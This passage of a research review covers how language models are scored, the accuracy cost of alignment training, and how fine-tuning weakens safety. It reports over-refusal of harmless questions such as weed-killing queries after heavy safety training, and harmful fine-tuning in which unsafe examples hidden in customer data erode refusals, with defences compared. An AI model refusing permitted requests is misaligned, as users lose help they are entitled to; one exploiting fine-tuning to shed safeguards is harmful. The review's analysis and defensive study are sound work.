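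Accuracy can depend on whether evaluation software treats the space after "Answer:" as part of the prompt or as part of the token for the answer letter. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on 15 models. On MMLU the differences were all below 3 points, but they changed which model came first. On another test, the choice changed one large model's accuracy by about 11%. Attaching the space to the letter generally gave better results.

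All these failures are hard to notice because comparing a fixed set of options always produces a winner, even when the model gives the whole set almost no probability. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the "option mass", the total probability that the model gives to the first tokens of the options. In the worked example it is 0.50, the sum of the probabilities of "A" and "B".

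One test prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. On one item, a Qwen3 model gave "A" a probability of almost 1 and the five numbers a combined probability of about 5 in a trillion, so it was about to answer the quoted question instead of the one about readers. The scorer then rescaled the five probabilities to add up to 1, which made them look like an ordinary forecast.

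Guo and colleagues tested how well such forecasts separated items that a reader model got right from items it got wrong. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right item receives a higher forecast than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Three Qwen3 models averaged 0.49, which rose to 0.62 when the evaluators began the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". On all nine models they checked, the median option mass was below one half without this prefix and above one half with it.

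Ordinary multiple-choice tests probably fail less badly than this, since the prompt here contained two competing questions. But measuring option mass is easy and doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so there is little reason to skip it. It isn't sufficient, though, because even with the prefix, the forecasts had a slightly larger average squared error than a constant forecast of 50%. Guo and colleagues also recommend checking which token is most likely overall, reading what the model writes next, and making sure the options don't all begin with the same token.

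### Shortcuts and answer matching

Another weakness of multiple-choice tests is that the options can give the answer away. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. On items it had not trained on, it got 39% on MMLU, where guessing yields 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where guessing yields 10%. On TruthfulQA v2, which has two options per question, it got 83%.

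Wrong options written by language models may be part of the reason a small model can be trained to pick correct answers from the options alone. MMLU-Pro added options written by GPT-4 Turbo to MMLU's original four, and this shortcut became much larger. These results show that shortcuts exist, but not that models normally use them. Without that training, the same small model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when given just the options.

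Chandak and colleagues compared scoring methods on hard maths problems. They used a rule-based program to check whether a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could solve each problem in free text. They then used Scott's π to measure how well each method agreed with that check. Scott's π is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means agreement at chance level and 1 means perfect agreement.

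| Scoring method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of each option, with only the question shown | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, without the correct answer | 0.72 |
| Answer matching by a model with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |

In 85% of the scoring errors from multiple choice, the model picked the right option for a problem that it did not solve in free text. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the value for log-likelihood may be very low because the model has no room to work before answering. This is a reason for caution about log-likelihood scores on problems that take several steps, including some in the maths test of Raimondi and colleagues. They argue for the method because it needs no parsing and gives the same result on every run, which is true but does not make the result a good measure of problem-solving.

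On MMLU-Pro and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, good answer-matching models agreed with human graders about as closely as the graders agreed with each other. Removing the options lowered GPQA-Diamond scores by more than 20% and changed the ranking of models. It did not make the evaluation more expensive, because models wrote longer replies when given options.

Answer matching works only when a question has one correct answer that a reader could reach without seeing the options. Filtering for such questions removed more than half of the items and left a higher proportion of science and maths questions. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the matcher with vague replies or several answers at once.

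The comparison also uses free-text answers as its standard, which suits a chatbot that people ask for facts. But when a model is used to label reviews as positive or negative, the labels are part of the task, so low agreement between its choices and its written answers is not a reason to reject a test that scores its choices.

### Before and after alignment training

Alignment training changes how a model starts and phrases its answers, so a scoring method can suit the base or the aligned version better. Base models often continue a prompt instead of answering it, so evaluators have tended to score them by their output probabilities. Aligned models answer in text, but often after an opening phrase.

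In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the base version of Gemma 4 31B spread its probability over a range of opening tokens when answering school maths problems, while the instruction-tuned version put 0.995 on a single one. When the researchers forced the tuned model to start with other tokens, it solved about as many problems. The opening was mainly a matter of style, and its probability revealed little about whether the model could do the maths.

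This change can create an apparent alignment tax. Suppose the base version of Gemma 7B had scored 45% on MMLU by either method, which is an invented figure. Given the aligned model's real scores in *Look at the Text*, the first-token method would then show a loss of about 15 points, and text matching a gain of about 6. The gain might also be misleading, since text matching penalises a base model that has the knowledge but does not write a clear answer. Option log-likelihood can mislead too, because a model that has learned to answer in full sentences may give a bare phrase like "Air bubbles" a lower probability than it used to. Alignment training can also change how well a model's probabilities match its chance of being right.

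Tokenization of the space before the answer letter can change whether instruction tuning appears to raise or lower accuracy. Gemma 3 4B gained 1.2 points on MMLU from instruction tuning when *Mind the Gap* put the space in the prompt, and lost 0.2 when it tokenized the space together with the letter. Both differences are small, but published claims about alignment taxes are sometimes based on differences of this size.

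In *From Understanding to Generation*, Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025) converted tests that require written answers to multiple choice and scored them by length-normalised log-likelihood. The two versions ranked eight models similarly, with rank correlations between 0.67 and 1.0 across maths, trivia, reading and coding. All eight were base models, so the result supports using these low-compute scores to track a base model during training, but doesn't show that they compare base and aligned models fairly. Scoring by the likelihood of the correct answer alone ranked the models almost in reverse on trivia (−0.90). That method gives a model credit for assigning the correct answer a high probability, even when the model assigns a wrong answer a higher one.

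Prefilling both versions of a model with the same words removes some of the difference in format, but may not remove all of it. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) asked models to choose a number and measured the probability that they would reply with a number and nothing else. For one instruction-tuned Mistral model, this probability was below 1 in 10,000 even with a prefix. Option mass is therefore worth reporting for both versions. It also matters for the study of games by Shapira and colleagues, because their comparison depends partly on how much probability the aligned models gave to the possible decisions. If several scoring methods show a similar loss and option mass is high throughout, a change of format is unlikely to explain the loss.

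### Unequal classes and macro-F1

Even with perfectly extracted labels, accuracy can mislead when one class is much more common than another. Suppose 950 of 1,000 customer messages are routine and 50 are urgent. A model that labels every message "routine" is 95% accurate but finds no urgent messages. A second model finds 40 of the 50 urgent messages but also marks 60 routine ones as urgent. Most people would prefer the second model, even though it is only 93% accurate.

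F1 measures performance on one class at a time. It combines precision, the share of messages given a label that really belong to that class, with recall, the share of messages in the class that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For urgent messages, the second model has a precision of 40/100 and a recall of 40/50, so its F1 is 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / 1.2 = 0.53. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the classes' F1 scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

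| Invented example | Accuracy | F1, routine | F1, urgent | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels everything "routine" | 95% | 0.97 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Finds 40 of 50 urgent messages | 93% | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

Papers sometimes report a weighted F1 instead, which weights each class's F1 by the size of the class. The largest class then dominates the score again, so the model that never finds an urgent message gets a weighted F1 of 0.93.

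Accuracy and F1 can differ just as much in practice. One of the answer extractors in *Look at the Text* had an accuracy of 0.986 but an F1 of 0.570, presumably a macro average, on a set whose labels included refusals and "I don't know" as well as the ordinary options. A few mistakes on rare labels would produce this gap, and an extractor that misses refusals is a poor tool for comparing aligned models.

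Macro-F1 also depends on how the evaluator treats unanswered items. If they count as errors, an unanswered urgent message lowers the recall of the urgent class but leaves the precision of both classes unchanged. If the evaluator drops them, a model can raise its score by leaving the hardest messages unanswered. Rare classes also make the score noisy. With only 50 urgent messages, each one a model misses lowers the recall of the urgent class by 2 percentage points.

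## What alignment training does to accuracy

Published estimates of the alignment tax range from no measurable loss to about a quarter of a model's score. The studies used different training data and tests, and several processes can lower a score after alignment training.

### Four proposed causes

A model stores its abilities in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Preference data rewards better answers to users' requests but does not reward the model for staying good at French or arithmetic. As training changes the weights, abilities that depended on the old values can decay, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If this is the main cause of lost accuracy, accuracy should fall more with more training and less when the weights stay close to their starting values.

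Two training goals can also conflict. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that loss fastest, so training takes small steps the opposite way. Let g₁ be the gradient of the preference loss and g₂ the gradient of the loss on some other task, such as translation. A step of size η that lowers the preference loss changes the translation loss by about

−η · (g₁ · g₂)

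where g₁ · g₂ is the dot product of the two gradients. If it is positive, the step improves both tasks. If it is negative, the step improves preference and makes translation worse. Forgetting can happen without a lasting conflict of this kind, because many small and nearly harmless steps may add up to a large change. The distinction matters in practice. A developer can avoid needless drift at little cost, but a true conflict forces a choice between preference and accuracy.

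The third cause is a change in answer format, which can lower a score even if the model has lost no knowledge. The fourth is refusals in the training data. A model trained on many refusals may start to evade harmless questions, and part of its training data is replies that contain very little information.

### Losses since InstructGPT

To repair part of InstructGPT's losses on public benchmarks, Ouyang and colleagues added one term to the RLHF objective:

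γ · average of log π(t)

where t is a piece of ordinary text and γ sets the weight of the added term. The gradient of that term pulls the weights towards values that still predict ordinary text well, so papers often describe the method as mixing in pretraining gradients.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tracked the loss of accuracy during training. The researchers started with OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on conversations with ChatGPT. They then had the model write several answers to each prompt, trained it on the highest-reward answer to each, and repeated the cycle. As the reward rose, the model kept getting worse at reading comprehension and translation, where some of InstructGPT's loss had also remained. Accuracy on common-sense questions rose at first and fell only later.

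The common-sense tests were the only classification tasks in the set. An evaluator who ran only those tests and stopped training early would have reported that alignment improved the model, although it was already getting worse at translation.

Lin and colleagues also tried replaying some of the original training text, as Ouyang and colleagues had. Replay did worse than weight averaging, a simpler remedy, on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much replayed text as RLHF data. They suggest the replayed sample was too small, since it covered only about 0.01% of the original training text.

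In *The Poison of Alignment*, Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of refusals in the training data. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on conversations from their own chat app combined with a public dataset, then repeated the fine-tuning after removing what they called aligned answers. Most of these answers did not give the user the requested information.

| Score (%) | Before fine-tuning | Tuned with aligned answers | Tuned without them |
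|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 45.9 | 45.6 | 49.3 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 32.0 | 34.3 | 35.7 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 14.0 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 31.6 | 22.6 | 28.1 |

Bekbayev and colleagues put the harm at 4–33%, but these percentages are the gains from removing the aligned answers. As losses, they are 4–25%, or 1.4 to 5.5 points. The largest percentage is the least reliable because it comes from HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, and reflects an increase from 15 solved problems to 20.

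The experiment also has no control for data quality. The filter removed about a third of the data, including evasive replies to harmless prompts, and a filter for unhelpful replies of any kind might have had the same effect. Both tuned models did worse than the original on coding and reading, so fine-tuning itself caused part of the loss. The paper also contains no safety scores. The result therefore supports the modest claim that a dataset full of uninformative replies makes a worse model, but it gives little evidence of how much accuracy a model loses for a given amount of safety.

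More recent figures come from Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*. They ran DPO on two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using a public set of human preferences with separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness, each with more than 42,000 training pairs. The table gives the change in points after training on all the pairs in one part.

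| Test | Llama, helpfulness | Llama, harmlessness | Qwen, helpfulness | Qwen, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (options) | −2.6 | −3.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (options) | −2.1 | −3.8 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| IFEval (written; follows instructions) | −9.9 | −6.4 | −6.0 | −2.8 |
| HumanEval (written; coding) | −3.7 | −5.5 | −4.9 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K (written; school maths) | −8.6 | −8.3 | −0.2 | −3.3 |

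In every column, scores fell more on average on the three tests with written answers than on the two multiple-choice tests. After helpfulness training, the Llama model's scores fell by an average of 7.4 points on written answers and 2.3 points on multiple choice, so an evaluation that used only MMLU would have missed most of the decline.

Part of this gap may come from the scoring. Kim and colleagues scored the multiple-choice tests by log-likelihood and the others from generated text, so a change in how the model writes could affect only the scores from generated text. This hardly matters for IFEval, which measures whether the model follows instructions about its output, so a change in format can be a real failure. For school maths, we would need to read the replies to tell whether the model got more answers wrong or only wrote them differently.

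The preference pairs also date from 2022, and their preferred replies are probably worse than what either chat model would have written on its own. The accuracy losses may therefore be larger than a developer would see with newer data.

### Why some studies find little loss

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests with safe replies, most of them refusals. Adding a few hundred of these safety examples, about 3% of the data, made the models substantially safer without significantly lowering their scores on standard benchmarks. With more safety examples, the models began to refuse harmless questions, such as "How can I kill weeds?", that resembled harmful ones. The accuracy tests covered everyday physics, school science and yes-or-no questions about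 a passage, so they could not measure these mistaken refusals.

The studies differ in what they compared the aligned model with.

| Study | Model sizes | Comparison model | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 3 billion, later 7 billion | Fine-tuned model before RLHF | Common sense rose, then fell; reading and translation fell |
| Bekbayev and colleagues | 7 billion | Same data without aligned answers | Lower on all four tests, by 1.4 to 5.5 points |
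| Bianchi and colleagues | 7 and 13 billion | Same instructions without safety examples | No significant loss |
| Kim and colleagues | 7 and 8 billion | Finished chat model before extra DPO | Average loss of 1.5 to 5.4 points |

The type of task explains some of the disagreement. Bianchi and colleagues tested accuracy only on questions with fixed options, the type on which Lin and colleagues and Kim and colleagues also found the smallest or latest losses. But the scoring method usually changes with the task, so it could also explain the difference. To separate the two explanations, a study would have to score the same multiple-choice questions both by option probability and by written answer, before and after alignment. None of the four studies did this.

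The training recipe probably explains more. Uninformative replies made up about a third of Bekbayev and colleagues' data, roughly ten times the share that Bianchi and colleagues needed for a large gain in safety. The amount of training matters too. When Kim and colleagues trained on a random 5% of the preference pairs, the average loss in accuracy fell by at least half in all four settings. The full helpfulness set took about 1,000 training steps and the 5% sample about 50, which fits the idea that the loss comes largely from the weights drifting over many steps.

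The effect of model size is harder to assess. Kim and colleagues trained two models of almost the same size on the same pairs, yet Llama lost more than twice as much as Qwen on helpfulness and more than three times as much on harmlessness. Something about a model's earlier training must therefore matter, even between models of similar size. All four studies used open models with at most 13 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the much larger models that companies now sell. InstructGPT is the main evidence from a larger proprietary model, and it is several years old.

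Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, may be a special case. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) reviewed papers up to June 2025 and concluded that the leading reasoning models were often at least as vulnerable on safety as other models. Developers therefore have a reason to add safety training after reasoning training, but *Safety Tax* (2025) reported that this restores safety and weakens reasoning. A plausible explanation is that a typical safety example is a short refusal with no working, which teaches the model the opposite of the habit it has just learned. If that is right, safety examples that include careful working should reduce accuracy less.

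### Losses that accuracy does not show

A model can keep its accuracy and still become less useful, because its confidence no longer means much. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are right. A common measure, the expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

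where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total.

Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions both before and after alignment training, but its confidence on every question rises from 72% to 92%. Its accuracy has not changed, but its calibration error has grown from 2 percentage points to 22. A company that has a person check every answer below 90% confidence would go from checking every answer to checking none.

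*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) found that the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models followed instructions better than the base versions but were worse calibrated, with inflated confidence. Accuracy scores don't measure this drawback of alignment, which is serious for classification because software often acts on the confidence as well as the label.

Alignment training can also make a model's answers to the same question more alike. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) uses the phrase "alignment tax" for this effect rather than for lost accuracy. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA and grouped answers with similar wording. All ten answers fell into one group for 1.0% of questions with the base version of Qwen3 14B and for 28.5% with the aligned version.

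This matters for systems that estimate uncertainty by asking a model the same question several times. If all ten answers agree whether or not they are right, repeating the question doesn't help estimate uncertainty. In Liu's larger run on 790 questions, token probabilities still carried a little information in these cases, with an AUC of 0.60.

The result also depends on the training recipe. In one family of 7-billion-parameter models, the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. In another family, which used a different preference-training recipe, the share was only 0.5%.

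The exact figures are open to doubt. Liu's main runs cut answers off at 40 tokens, and short answers look more alike. On a set of 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens lowered the share from 32% to 8%, although the abstract gives 33.5% for a larger sample at the same length. The reported shares also rise with the similarity threshold for grouping, although the paper's stated rule should make them fall. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure of similarity on LLaMA 7B and found less varied answers after three of the four alignment methods it tested.

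### Alignment has more than one axis

The same alignment training can improve one desirable property and damage another, so alignment is not a single quantity to be traded against accuracy. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) measured five properties of four open models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. They trained the models on general human preferences, using supervised fine-tuning followed by either DPO or PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

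| Property | Test | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Says that an immoral act is not immoral | From 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) |
| Stereotypes | Agrees with a biased statement | Up by 150% |
| Truthfulness | Multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA | Down by 25% |
| Privacy | Reveals a secret from earlier in the conversation | Up by 12% |
| Toxicity | Toxic continuation of a text | No clear change |

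The improvement in ethics and the rise in stereotypes may have the same cause. Li and colleagues presented 983 immoral acts and asked whether each was against human morality, so "yes" was always correct. They also asked whether the model agreed with 1,152 biased statements, and counted agreement as bias. A model that became more likely to say yes would therefore do better on ethics and worse on bias, even if its moral judgment had not changed. Li and colleagues suspect that helpfulness data made the models more inclined to agree with users. Adding some innocent acts to the ethics test would show how much of the improvement comes from better moral judgment.

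Most of the change in stereotypes and truthfulness came from the supervised stage, before any reinforcement learning or DPO, so replacing RLHF with another algorithm would probably leave most of the problem in place. The extra leaks of private information came mainly from the later stage. Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models, but they did not test any.

The choice of algorithm still matters for safety. Janiak and colleagues trained the same version of LLaMA 7B on the same instruction and safety data using PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO uses single answers labeled "desirable" or "undesirable" instead of pairs. ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary supervised fine-tuning and doesn't need a fixed starting model for comparison. They used a larger Llama model to measure how often each version gave harmful help with an unsafe request. The table gives the results at temperature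 1.

| Share of unsafe requests wrongly answered | Prompts like the training data | BeaverTails prompts | DataAdvisor prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety data | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |

On prompts from the training distribution, the safety scores of PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO were within 7 points of each other. On the DataAdvisor prompts, KTO and ORPO failed on more than a third of requests, while PPO and DPO failed on about 2%. Testing only on the training distribution would have missed nearly all of that difference.

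No method scored best on every measure. Models trained with DPO and KTO gave the most factual answers to unfamiliar prompts, but their answers were often longer than the starting model's, while PPO tended to produce more concise ones. The factuality scores came from judge models rather than an answer key, so they do not show which method best preserves classification accuracy. The ranking also depends on one small model and one set of training settings per method. For instance, when Janiak and colleagues let PPO move the model further from its starting point, false refusals rose steeply.

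### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to average the weights from before and after alignment training. If θ₀ stands for the old weights and θ for the new ones, the averaged model has the weights

(1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ

where α is between 0 and 1. No further training is necessary, and the result is a single model that costs no more to run. Lin and colleagues compared this with stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, training only a small set of added weights, and several other methods. All of them reduced the loss on benchmarks, and all gave up some reward in exchange. Averaging gave the best combinations of reward and benchmark scores across nearly all settings.

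Lin and colleagues offer a simplified explanation of why averaging two networks produces a working one. Each network relies on a set of features, any of which can fail. When two tasks use related features, the averaged network can draw on both sets and is less likely to fail. The lower layers of a language model handle basic properties of words that most tasks need, and averaging only those layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores, as expected from this explanation. Lin and colleagues then gave different parts of the network their own values of α, which improved the trade-off further. They confirmed the improvement on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with GPT-4 and an open preference model as judges.

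Averaging can also restore some calibration. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* reports that the averaged Gemma 3 models did better than a straight line between the scores of the base and aligned versions. This result is useful but limited, because a model above that line can still follow instructions less well than the aligned version and be less well calibrated than the base version.

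Null-space methods try to prevent the damage during training. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, the starting point is a set of internal inputs that a layer receives when the model works on general tasks. If K is a matrix of those inputs and W holds the layer's weights, the layer's output is WK. The method restricts the safety update Δ so that ΔK = 0. It follows that

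(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

and the layer's output on those inputs stays exactly the same.

In a small invented example, a unit has two weights and one general input, (1, 1). Safety training would change the weights by (3, 1), shifting the output on the general input by 3 + 1 = 4. The method removes the part of the change that points along (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1), which does not shift that output. On a harmful prompt with the input (2, 0), the original change would have shifted the output by 6, but the restricted change shifts it by only 2, so protecting the general task removes two-thirds of the update's effect on the harmful prompt.

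This addresses gradient conflict more directly than averaging does. But the guarantee covers only inputs that resemble the ones in K, and each independent input a developer adds to K leaves fewer directions for safety training to use. For example, if recognising a harmful request depends on the same directions as general knowledge of chemistry, the method has to give up some of one or the other.

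As a third remedy, Kim and colleagues give each preference pair a risk score and train only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. The score is the sum of three features, which they first tested separately by sorting the pairs into fifths by each feature and training a Llama model on each fifth.

The first feature is how strongly the original model favours one of the two replies, measured by average log-probability per token. Training on a pair teaches the model little if it already prefers the better reply, while reversing a strong preference for the worse reply takes a large change to the weights. Training on the fifth of pairs with the weakest preferences lowered general ability by 0.08 points, compared with 3.48 points for the fifth with the strongest.

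The second feature is the difference in length between the replies. DPO trains the model to increase a margin that depends on each reply's total log-probability, and the change in this total can grow with length. Suppose the preferred reply has 300 tokens and the other has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The margin grows by 3 − 1 = 2, although the model has learned nothing about which reply is better. The accuracy loss was 0.38 points in the fifth of the data with the most similar reply lengths and 2.19 points in the fifth with the least similar.

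The last feature is how much a pair's vocabulary overlaps with that of the general benchmarks. The loss showed no trend across the fifths, although Kim and colleagues expected a large overlap to cause conflicting gradients and therefore more forgetting. The overlap did predict how well the model learned the preferences, with a gain of 3.80 points in the lowest fifth and 1.67 in the highest, so they still included it in the score.

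The table compares the selected pairs with the full data and with a random 5%. "Loss" is the average drop on the five general tests, and "gain" is the rise in the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the preferred reply the higher probability. Both are in points.

| Training data | Llama, helpfulness: loss / gain | Llama, harmlessness: loss / gain | Qwen, helpfulness: loss / gain | Qwen, harmlessness: loss / gain |
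|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.35 / 3.76 | 5.42 / 8.67 | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.49 / 8.06 |
| Random 5% | 2.09 / 3.16 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.70 / 3.46 |
| Selected 5% | 0.86 / 4.61 | 0.93 / 10.82 | 0.38 / 3.39 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

Training on the selected pairs gave better results than training on the full data on both measures in all four settings, so most of the original accuracy loss was unnecessary for the preference gain. Much of the reduction in accuracy loss comes from training on less data. For Llama on harmlessness, careful selection preserved only 0.15 points more accuracy than random selection. Careful selection has a clearer advantage in preference learning, especially for Qwen, which lost about half of the preference gain when trained on a random 5% of the data.

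Kim and colleagues tuned their score's settings on a held-out part of the same general benchmarks, so their results probably slightly overstate how well the method would work on new tasks. A larger uncertainty is whether the gain extends to the answers a model writes. The evaluation measures which of two existing replies the model assigns a higher probability, and a model can improve at that without writing safer or more popular answers.

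## What training on a classification task does to safety

Improving a model's classification accuracy can also make it less safe. A company that wants a model to sort reviews or news stories usually takes an aligned model and trains it further on its own labelled examples. The model becomes more accurate on the company's task, and sometimes also more willing to answer harmful requests. Several AI developers sell this fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads a file of examples, and the provider trains and hosts the model. The provider is then responsible for the model's replies, even though the customer chose the fine-tuning data.

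Most measurements of how training on a classification task affects safety come from papers that propose defences against customers who include unsafe examples in the training file, by accident or on purpose. The safety losses in these papers may therefore come from learning the task, from the unsafe examples, or from both.

### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Training a model to classify sentiment changes weights that its refusals also depend on. A training step that improves classification can therefore make harmful answers more likely, even though the training data contains none, just as a step that improves preference scores can make translation worse.

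*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for how training on one example affects the model's answer to a test prompt. The effect depends partly on how similarly a change in the weights alters the model's outputs for the example and the prompt. A film review with a one-word label probably has little in common with a request for a phishing email, so each training step on the review should only slightly weaken the model's refusal of that request. An everyday request with a long, helpful reply is probably a closer match. If so, training on open-ended requests should weaken refusals more than training on labels does. However, the formula describes a single small step, and small changes could still add up over many steps and weaken refusals.

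Task data also contains no refusals. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that ordinary supervised training can implicitly teach a model to answer every prompt. If a customer trains a model on a thousand arithmetic problems, all with full solutions, the loss does not reward the model for continuing to decline other requests.

Refusals may be especially fragile because they depend heavily on the first few tokens of a reply. ConstrainedSFT, a defence based on this idea, limits how far training can change those tokens. Training on a classification task changes them directly, since the model learns to begin every reply with a label such as "positive" or "Sports".

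In the two papers that tested direct requests, training on harmless data had little measured effect on safety. After training on 1,000 harmless arithmetic problems, the Llama 2 model of Nguyen and colleagues had a harmful score of 2.1%. In a similar test in *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a Llama 3 model scored 15.1%. The paper's main results don't include that model's score before training, but it was probably near 15%, because the model scored 14.8% when a tenth of the examples were unsafe and each training step was only a tenth as large. Vennemeyer and colleagues found growing damage from harmless task data, but they tested with prompts designed to get around safety training. Harmless data may weaken a model's resistance to such prompts before it visibly affects responses to plain requests.

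### The standard protocol

Nguyen et al. and Liu et al. use similar procedures. Both fine-tune a safety-trained model on about 1,000 examples and report fine-tuning accuracy alongside the harmful score. Most of the examples come from a single task, taken from one of four public datasets. By default, the rest (20% in Nguyen et al. and 10% in Liu et al.) pair a harmful request with an answer that complies.

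| Dataset | Task | Test items | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | Label a sentence from a film review as positive or negative | 872 | The reply matches the label |
| AGNEWS | Sort a news article into World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech | 1,000 | The reply matches the category |
| GSM8K | Solve a school maths problem | 1,000 | The final answer is right |
| AlpacaEval | Reply to an everyday request | 105 | GPT-4 prefers the reply to a reference answer |

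Nguyen and colleagues used these test sizes. Liu and colleagues used the same sizes for SST2, AGNEWS and GSM8K but left out AlpacaEval. Only SST2 and AGNEWS are classification tasks. Papers label all four columns "fine-tuning accuracy", although the AlpacaEval figure is a win rate.

The SST2 prompt tells the model to "respond only positive or negative", and the evaluator compares the generated text with the correct label. A refusal or any other reply counts as an error. It is unclear from the published rule whether "The sentiment is positive" would match. This hardly matters for a model that has just trained on hundreds of bare labels, but it would matter in a comparison with the model before training, which might recognise the sentiment and reply in a full sentence. Neither paper's main results include that comparison, so readers can't tell how much accuracy the customer gained in exchange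 for any loss of safety.

To measure the harmful score, Nguyen and colleagues used 699 harmful prompts in 14 categories, and Liu and colleagues used 1,000. Both judged the answers with the moderation classifier of Ji and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues also noticed that the parts of a widely used collection of harmful prompts meant for safety training, unsafe fine-tuning examples and testing overlapped. They built three separate sets because a defence can look better than it is if the model has already trained on refusals to the test prompts.

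Liu and colleagues took training data from this collection but also tested on two other sets of harmful prompts. On those sets, their own defence, Surgery, lowered the harmful scores to 9.5% and 13.0%, from 28.8% and 30.9% without a defence. Another defence, SPARD, lowered the harmful score from 27.6% to 20.6% on the usual prompts, but on one of the other sets its score was 30.0%, slightly worse than with no defence.

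The same share of unsafe examples can also make up very different shares of the training tokens, depending on the task. Suppose 800 of 1,000 examples have one-token labels and the other 200 have unsafe answers of 100 tokens each. The unsafe answers are 20% of the examples but 96% of the tokens that the model learns to predict. If the 800 harmless examples were maths solutions of 100 tokens each, the unsafe answers would be 20% of the tokens. This may be why, without a defence, both papers found higher harmful scores after training on SST2 than on GSM8K. Learning sentiment analysis probably did not itself cause the difference.

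### What the defences cost

The table gives results from Nguyen and colleagues for Llama 2 7B. Each cell shows the harmful score followed by fine-tuning accuracy, both in percent. Vaccine and Booster change the safety training that precedes training on the customer's data. Lisa alternates between the customer's examples and safety examples. Antibody also changes the earlier safety training, then gives less weight to any example the model is still likely to refuse.

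| Defence | SST2 | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 / 92.7 | 23.9 / 10.9 | 39.5 / 61.4 |
| Vaccine | 44.2 / 91.7 | 23.6 / 11.7 | 55.9 / 54.3 |
| Lisa | 22.9 / 92.5 | 5.9 / 9.2 | 11.4 / 57.6 |
| Booster | 14.3 / 92.6 | 9.1 / 16.3 | 36.9 / 65.2 |
| Antibody | 1.5 / 93.6 | 1.2 / 15.1 | 24.2 / 58.1 |

Lisa shows the expected trade-off on arithmetic, cutting the harmful score by 18 points and accuracy by 1.7 points. Both also fell on the other two models in the paper, with accuracy losses of 0.8 points on Qwen 2 7B and 1.8 on Gemma 2 9B. The 1.7-point loss is small compared with the large gain in safety, but it is a sizeable fraction of the initial accuracy, which was only 10.9%.

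Booster and Antibody improved both safety and accuracy scores on arithmetic, so a safer model need not be less accurate. Booster's version of safety training apparently left the model better able to learn arithmetic. It also beat ordinary training when all the data was harmless (16.5% against 12.2%), so the accuracy gain does not seem to come from ignoring the unsafe examples.

Antibody still involved a trade-off. When Nguyen and colleagues added its parts one at a time, giving less weight to suspicious examples lowered the harmful score from 13.0% to 4.4% but also lowered accuracy from 16.0% to 13.8%. A further change to the earlier safety training then recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

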